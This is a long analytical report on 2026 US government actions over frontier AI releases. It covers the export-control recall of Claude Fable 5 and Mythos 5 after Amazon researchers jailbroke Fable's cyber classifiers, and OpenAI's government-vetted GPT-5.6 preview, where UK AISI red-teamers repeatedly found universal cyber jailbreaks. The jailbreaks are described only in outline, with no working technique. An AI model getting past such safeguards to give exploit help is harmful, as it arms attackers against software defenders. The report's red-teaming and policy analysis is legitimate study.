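The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes that the informal system has continued and absorbed the formal one. In an article written after the framework was completed in August, it concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the unpublished framework, the action against Anthropic and OpenAI's later agreement to limit a launch at the government's request together amount to one. Its evidence is mostly about how officials behaved after the order was signed, which is the right place to look because the order's text imposes no licence. The think tank still accepts that the action against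 Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

Others think the review should have been compulsory from the start. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president in May to require testing of advanced models. An article in Just Security says the order's main flaw is that it didn't make the review mandatory. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that a mandatory system would need the kind of measurement the classified benchmark provides. If Congress made the review mandatory, much of the system needed to run it would already exist.

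## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026: a recall three days after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop foreign nationals from using either model. By about 10 pm, it had switched both off for everyone. The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

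### The launch and the testing before it

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anyone who bypassed all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have gained abilities that Anthropic had refused to offer the public in April.

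Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's account of the affair, says that the classifiers block both plainly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers is likely to reach something in the margin. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would annoy users. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

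According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the recall, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate any misuse that got through.

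Officials apparently knew the launch date. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release and that the government did not object. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays a similar report from The Information. Even if both are correct, the lack of an objection was not an approval, because no process existed on 9 June for approving the model. The agencies had until August to design the review in the executive order.

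Some officials may also have opposed the launch without telling Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

### The phone calls and the order

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. In the days after launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable and documented a jailbreak, which the company promptly reported to Anthropic.

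Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. The sources said Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Trump approved the decision to cut off access, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

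Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 pm call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports a public post from the next day by David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In all three accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal before they ordered anything, and Anthropic kept the models online.

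Anthropic could hardly have designed and tested a repair in 90 minutes, so its choice that afternoon was whether to pause access. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order, and complained of a "lack of seriousness" at the company. Anthropic considered the finding too minor to justify a pause. It argued in its statement that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials treated every company this way.

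### How a ban on foreign nationals became a recall

The Commerce Department's power to license exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies through the Export Administration Regulations. Congress has not given the department a general power to recall AI models.

Under these rules, an export can happen inside the United States. If an American company gives controlled technical drawings to a Canadian engineer in its California office, the rules treat this as an export to Canada, called a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule covers releasing technology or source code to anyone in the United States who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident.

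Companies can usually check a published list to see whether they need a licence. BIS can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately and without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

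Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic this kind of letter on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes, says that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

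The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An American address or payment card does not prove citizenship. Business customers' users were even harder to check because these customers often build a model into their own software, so Anthropic may see requests from an American company's account without knowing that a German or Indian employee is sending them. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards. Because the restriction took effect immediately, Anthropic cut off access for everyone.

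Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this was the purpose, and that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by turning the models off. Sacks's account supports that argument, since he says officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, not to screen out foreigners. When the company refused, export controls let officials order nearly the same result.

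### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

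Neither section fits the letter well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national, including citizens of allies. Section 4817 sets out interagency and public notice steps, and on 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed them, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

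The larger difficulty is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. A person who obtains the weights clearly has the technology, but Fable's customers received only answers to their requests, never the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The bureau still had them on its website in June. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

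The government could answer that access lets foreigners copy the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a developer collects a huge number of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, this argument probably wouldn't persuade a court. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a controlled release.

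Rozenshtein also considers the argument that a dangerous answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a controlled attack tool. On this theory, a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Fable's safeguards were too weak to stop such answers. The order's legality would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which the government and Anthropic disputed.

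Lawyers reached different overall views. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

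The department has not given up the power it claimed. At the July hearing, Kessler warned that BIS could still restrict the models of any company that ignored the process in the executive order, according to S&P Global.

### What Amazon's researchers found

According to Anthropic, the researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The company's 12 June statement had mentioned only that the model identified minor flaws that were already known.

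Sacks described a much more serious problem. He wrote that the jailbreak defeated the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities, and that it was hard not to call a bypass serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon.

In response, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

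Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but some security specialists agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. About 100 security professionals, from companies including Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). The signatories argued that the Mythos models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

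Still, the comparison shows only what the researchers obtained, and somebody else might have taken the technique further. A jailbreak of Fable could release Mythos-level abilities that Haiku 4.5 doesn't have. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a gap in Fable's safeguards is more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model's, even if the first people to find it got nothing dangerous. Anthropic answered that the gap was narrow and led only into the safety margin.

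Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces the disagreement to two tests for controlling a model. A government could ask how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, in which case Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence. Or it could treat a dangerous capability as sufficient reason for control, whether or not other models have it, and then the comparison hardly matters. Hoefer takes the second, stricter test seriously because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But almost every frontier model has some dangerous capability, so the department could have used the same reasoning against Anthropic's competitors. The department never published the standard it applied.

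CAISI's opinion would help settle the matter, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. The company writes that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate. Kessler gave the House committee a different impression, saying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and naming CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments. The two accounts could both be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but more senior officials thought the remaining risk was too high. Anthropic also does not say when CAISI's researchers formed their view, so they may have done so only after the order.

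### Other worries about Mythos

The jailbreak cannot explain the whole order, because it affected Fable and the letter also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given fewer safeguards and offered only to partners.

Officials were also concerned about who those partners were. According to the Washington Post, as Herrera and Nolan relay it, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, and the discovery damaged trust between Anthropic and the security agencies. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

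Semafor reported, based on one source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware.

An official also told Axios, in a remark quoted by Transformer, that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This implies that the government wanted more time, which Anthropic could not have provided by improving Fable's safeguards. The controls lasted only a few weeks, but that is equally consistent with officials waiting for Anthropic to fix the jailbreak.

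### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with another part of the government. The Pentagon had wanted a new contract letting it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance within the United States and the control of autonomous weapons. The talks failed early in 2026, and the administration responded with the supply chain label and the ban on federal use that a court later blocked temporarily. The label, which no American business had received before, also barred defence contractors from using the models in their work for the Pentagon.

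Anthropic also faced personal and political hostility. In October 2025, Sacks had accused the company of using fear to get regulation that suited it. After the recall, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Kahn recounts that an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris to review Amazon's report had not helped, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat".

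Sacks denied any connection between the export controls and these earlier disputes. But The Decoder called the tension with the Pentagon a likely factor, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

The public evidence does not settle whether the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic led to the recall. Hegseth's post shows that he welcomed the order but does not show that he had any part in it. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and relations between Anthropic and the government had improved after April, when the two began working together on Mythos. Two weeks after the recall, officials also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, although OpenAI had no comparable dispute with them. But they approached OpenAI before its launch and did not use export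 controls. The earlier dispute may well have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances on 12 June, even if it was not the reason they became alarmed.

### How the recall ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is.

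Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, ended the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. For this model, the Commerce Department was relying mainly on knowing who the users were. Lutnick also mentioned "significant progress" in the negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

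Fable 5 had to wait until 30 June. *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is striking because an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any preclearance requirement.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws that alarmed the government. The classifier therefore does little to keep that information from anyone, but it stops people from using this technique to look for more dangerous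 abilities in Fable.

That is much less than officials had reportedly demanded. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that the government wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, predicted in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that the company would probably add defences until the government was satisfied. He also warned that no such fix is permanent.

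Alongside the classifier, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them during the tests.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
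- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities in AI security and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company says some of this continues work it was already doing. The first commitment is broader than the review in the executive order, which covers only cyber capabilities and does not mention testing a model's safeguards. But the commitment sets no minimum period for the tests and gives officials no veto. The LessWrong post interprets it as covering only models that pose plausible risks, and notes that Anthropic seems to have released a lesser model, Claude Sonnet 5, without waiting for approval.

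Anthropic also proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives the user abilities well beyond those of existing tools, including weaker models |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks |
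| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try and needs little skill |
| Discoverability | People can easily find the technique, for example because it is already online |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low for capability gain and breadth. It might score high for ease, since the company told officials that the technique was relatively simple. The outline gives no method for combining the four scores, so people could disagree about the total. It also leaves governments to decide what score would justify a recall. Anthropic said it would begin adding protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, and that it was setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

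### What the recall cost

Customers had Fable 5 for three days, then lost access for more than 18. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could switch to Opus 4.8. But those that had built Fable into their products had to find every connection and reroute it. Greenberg Traurig also advised companies to check which foreign employees and contractors had been able to access the models, directly or through other software.

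The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, the version meant for repairing critical software, for two weeks or more. The 26 June permission covered only a set of American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest, including those abroad. In their open letter, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the security experts complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Partners presumably still had the older Mythos Preview, which would have reduced the loss.

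Fable 5 was also less useful when it came back. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish a rate. The LessWrong post *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained of restrictions on coding tasks and basic biology questions, and quotes one who had trouble while editing a contract. These complaints are anecdotal, but Moussouris had warned before the repair that any attempt to block the technique would make the model worse for defenders.

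Stamos argued that American developers would now have to refuse more security work from anyone outside a trusted group, and that security companies unable to build products on those terms would turn to Chinese models. *Fable 6 The Return of the King* argues that he exaggerates, because most security products do not need a model as strong as Fable and other American models remain ahead of the Chinese ones. It also predicts that the safeguards will become less obstructive over time.

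Anthropic's losses are harder to measure, and its announcement of the models' return gives no figure for lost revenue. When Herrera and Nolan called the controls an "existential threat" on 18 June, the company had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. Nobody knew then how long the controls would last, but they ended 12 days later. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its newest models for two weeks, and staff had to spend that time on negotiations and a new classifier. The company will also keep paying for the research teams and computing power it promised.

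Foreign customers learned that the US government could cut them off in an evening, and the order prompted calls abroad for technology that did not depend on the United States. Reinsch says that earlier strict American controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. Three weeks without Fable may be too short to have that effect, but a government deciding whether to rely on an American model now has to consider that access could be cut off again.

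## GPT-5.6, June and July 2026: a launch to customers the government approved

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026, the same day that the Commerce Department let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. The preview was open to about 20 companies, all of which the US government had approved. Everyone else got access on 9 July. Officials requested the limit but did not order it, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

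OpenAI offered the model in three versions. Sol is the most capable, Terra is a mid-priced version for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The limits applied to all three.

### From the first briefings to the request

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that by launch day OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for a month, including at Altman's White House meetings in early June. An unnamed source told Axios that this work began before Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. If so, fear of a similar recall cannot explain why OpenAI first approached the government, although it may explain what the company later accepted. These details probably came from OpenAI or people close to it, who had a reason to present the company as cooperative.

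The request to limit the launch came from ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House's science office, according to the same source. They cited security concerns while the administration was still working out how to test new models. OpenAI did not expect restrictions this severe, Axios reports, particularly the approval of each customer and the limit of about 20 customers at launch.

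Altman told his staff about the limited preview on 24 June, according to The Information. The same day he discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic less than two weeks earlier. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. No public evidence shows that Lutnick threatened to use export controls, but Altman knew that Lutnick's department had just used them.

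In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", and the release happened on that schedule.

### Who chose the customers

OpenAI executives told reporters that the company sent the government a list of proposed customers and got feedback on it, according to the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The executives said they could not share details of how the White House decided. By this account, officials could object to a customer but did not nominate any, so Altman slightly overstated their role when he complained publicly about "the government picking the customers", a remark TechCentral quotes from a Reuters report.

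OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), uses milder language than Altman's memo. It describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI told officials who they were. The memo is probably better evidence of how the company understood the arrangement, because Altman was explaining to his own staff why they could not launch as planned.

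The DeepLearning.AI article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisations they were. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials rejected anyone, preferred companies that defend critical systems, or treated competing companies alike. Anthropic, by contrast, had named its eleven launch partners for Mythos Preview in April.

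Foreign organisations could not join the preview at first. According to *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, an AFP report carried by eNCA, the partners were based in the United States, but their overseas employees could use the models too. A British engineer in an American bank's London office could therefore have access. Both the preview and the partial return of Mythos 5 relied on vetting organisations rather than checking each user's nationality, unlike the original order against Anthropic.

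OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some international partners, but it is unclear how many joined. In July, The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* still put the total at about 20. The list may hardly have grown, or the outlet may have repeated the June figure.

The Next Web also argues that the approved list went further than the executive order's voluntary review. That is only partly right, because under the order the developer and the government choose early partners together. The preview departed from the order in two other ways. Government testing continued after partners had the model, although the order gives the government access first. General release also waited for officials to finish, although the order requires no wait between partner access and general release.

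The limits also seem to have cut off people who were already using the model. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot service T3 Chat, wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not say why, but a limit of about 20 companies would explain it.

### Testing during the preview

CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Neither CAISI nor OpenAI has published the test results. OpenAI also planned to have human testers attack the safeguards for two more weeks, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

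More is known about the tests by other outsiders because OpenAI described them in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a technical report published with the general release. Four private firms had been looking for universal jailbreaks since 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, with no apparent loss of skill. In response, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

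UK AISI's testers could read OpenAI's exact policy wording, see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and find out immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers would lack these advantages and would probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks. Even so, GPT-5.6 went on general release with safeguards that the testers still expected to be able to break.

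The damage a jailbreak could do depends on what the model can do without safeguards. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The evidence for this is mixed. Sol completed "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, a difference of one is very weak evidence that Sol is more capable. OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into exploits, while producing about a third as many tokens.

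The security company Irregular was less impressed, judging Sol about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks, or slightly better. On its test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real products, Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges and none of the hardest ones.

OpenAI placed Sol below "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, which sets out its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In tests on software including the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and built parts of exploits but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

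The capability argument is weakest for Luna, which scored below GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own hacking exercises. The public had been using GPT-5.5 since April. Terra did a little better than GPT-5.5 on the same exercises. Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained why the limits covered all three versions. Officials may have asked OpenAI to limit the whole family, or OpenAI may have wanted to release the versions together.

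### What OpenAI changed before general release

Altman told CNBC on 9 July that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not say what the changes were, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (2026).

OpenAI published a technical report for each stage, and comparing them offers some clues. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) calls the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period". The July report calls them sufficient for general release and adds a passage on taking a "more conservative approach", which says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. OpenAI accepted that this would inconvenience some harmless users and let them retry a blocked request on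 a less capable model.

OpenAI based the tenfold figure on a comparison of Sol with older models rather than with the June version, so it does not show what changed during the preview. Both reports give the share of high-risk cyber cases in a test set that OpenAI's monitoring system caught, which was 81.6% in June and 80.6% in July. These results give no sign of better detection, although OpenAI could have made the system stricter in ways this test does not measure.

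The July report also mentions new limits on who can use the most permissive cyber tools. Individual users would need stronger account security, and OpenAI was taking further steps to restrict access by "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions". This would address the government's worry about foreign adversaries, but OpenAI does not attribute any of these changes to the talks and might have made them anyway.

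### Why OpenAI accepted, and what it objected to

OpenAI said it accepted because the preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks." It also hoped to help the administration develop a repeatable process for later models. Altman had given his staff much the same explanation. This reasoning makes sense only if OpenAI expected a launch without the government's agreement to take longer or go worse. Anthropic's models were still unavailable to most customers when OpenAI decided.

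OpenAI also had its own safety reason for stronger safeguards and a "phased release". It acknowledged in the announcement that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. OpenAI might therefore have started with a smaller group even without a government request, though probably not one that officials had to approve.

OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Access for defenders is important because OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If so, limiting access delays repairs as well as attacks. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to object, since The Next Web notes that rivals could court its business customers while GPT-5.6 was in preview.

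Altman did not object to testing itself. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", and told CNBC on the day of general release that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The June process was fairly quick, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair because nobody published the criteria for approving customers or ending the preview.

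### Whether the government gave permission

On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI announced late that night that it would release the models on Thursday. A White House official disputed that the administration had approved or cleared the launch. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the executive order's disclaimer on mandatory licensing and said that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

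The official was right that the law required no permission. OpenAI also described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Roytburg and Nolan. There is no public evidence that OpenAI would have broken any law by launching to everyone on 26 June.

It is harder to believe that the decisions rested entirely with OpenAI, because officials had asked for the limit and reviewed the customers. According to Axios, OpenAI said on launch day that the government supported its plans for a wider release unless the additional testing raised concerns. This suggests that both sides expected the tests to affect the release date. Smillie also reports that OpenAI itself said government leadership had given it a green light, so that claim does not depend only on an unnamed source.

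The two accounts may describe the same events. If officials ask a company to hold back a model and later say they have no further concerns, the White House can call this the end of a voluntary request, while the company can take it as permission to launch. The accounts differ over what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which OpenAI did not find out. Because OpenAI acted as if it needed the government's consent, the review worked in practice as a permission requirement.

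Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, had already described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime" that repurposes existing legal powers. His description fits the Anthropic order better than OpenAI's preview, because officials cited no legal power for the preview.

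### How the two June cases compare

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Export-control order with criminal and civil penalties | Request from two White House offices, with no public order |
| Who had access during the restrictions | Nobody at first; selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 US-based companies, including their overseas employees |
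| Days lost | More than 18 for Fable 5's users | Up to 13 between the preview and general release |
| What changed in the model | Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases | Altman mentioned "many changes" but gave no details |
| What the company said | Recalls over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new launches | The preview was the quickest way to a wide release, but should not become the default |

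The 13 days are an upper limit on the delay the government caused after 26 June, because OpenAI wanted more time for testing and might have chosen a phased release anyway. Any earlier delay can't be measured, since OpenAI never announced when it would otherwise have launched.

Timing and cooperation mostly explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request. Anthropic had already launched its model and kept it online when officials asked for its withdrawal. OpenAI agreed to the government's request before launching, so officials did not need an order. Access also differed because a short list of approved companies is much easier to apply than a ban on foreign users.

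It is less clear whether the government held the two companies to the same safety standard. Officials ordered a recall after Amazon reported a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. A month later they raised no public objection to GPT-5.6, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests. They may have had reasons to treat the models differently. OpenAI had already worked on the known jailbreaks, UK AISI had unusually detailed access, and, according to Roytburg and Nolan, Sol appears to lag slightly behind Mythos 5 in cyber ability. But the government has not said which of these mattered, or whether officials had seen UK AISI's findings before the release.

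Another OpenAI launch makes the standard even harder to identify. On 22 June, four days before the GPT-5.6 preview, the company updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for vetted defenders. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the update rivalled Mythos but met much less political resistance. OpenAI's vetting of users does not seem to explain the difference, because the Commerce Department included Mythos 5 in the recall even though Anthropic had also limited it to selected partners.

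The GPT-5.6 request weakens the claim that the administration was simply singling out Anthropic, but it doesn't show that officials treated the two companies equally. Both companies had reportedly told officials of their plans in advance, yet officials asked OpenAI for limits before its launch and approached Anthropic only after its own. The public record doesn't show why they approached OpenAI earlier. The recall may have made officials more careful, OpenAI's briefings may have been more thorough, or officials may have trusted OpenAI more.

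## GPT-6 Astra and the August framework: review becomes routine

On 17 July 2026, eight days after the general release of GPT-5.6, CNBC reported that the government was now deciding which organisations got access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a decision the companies had previously made themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays the claim that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval for their partner lists, through a programme called Gold Eagle.

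CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House disputed their account. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official who repeated the answer given about GPT-5.6, that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

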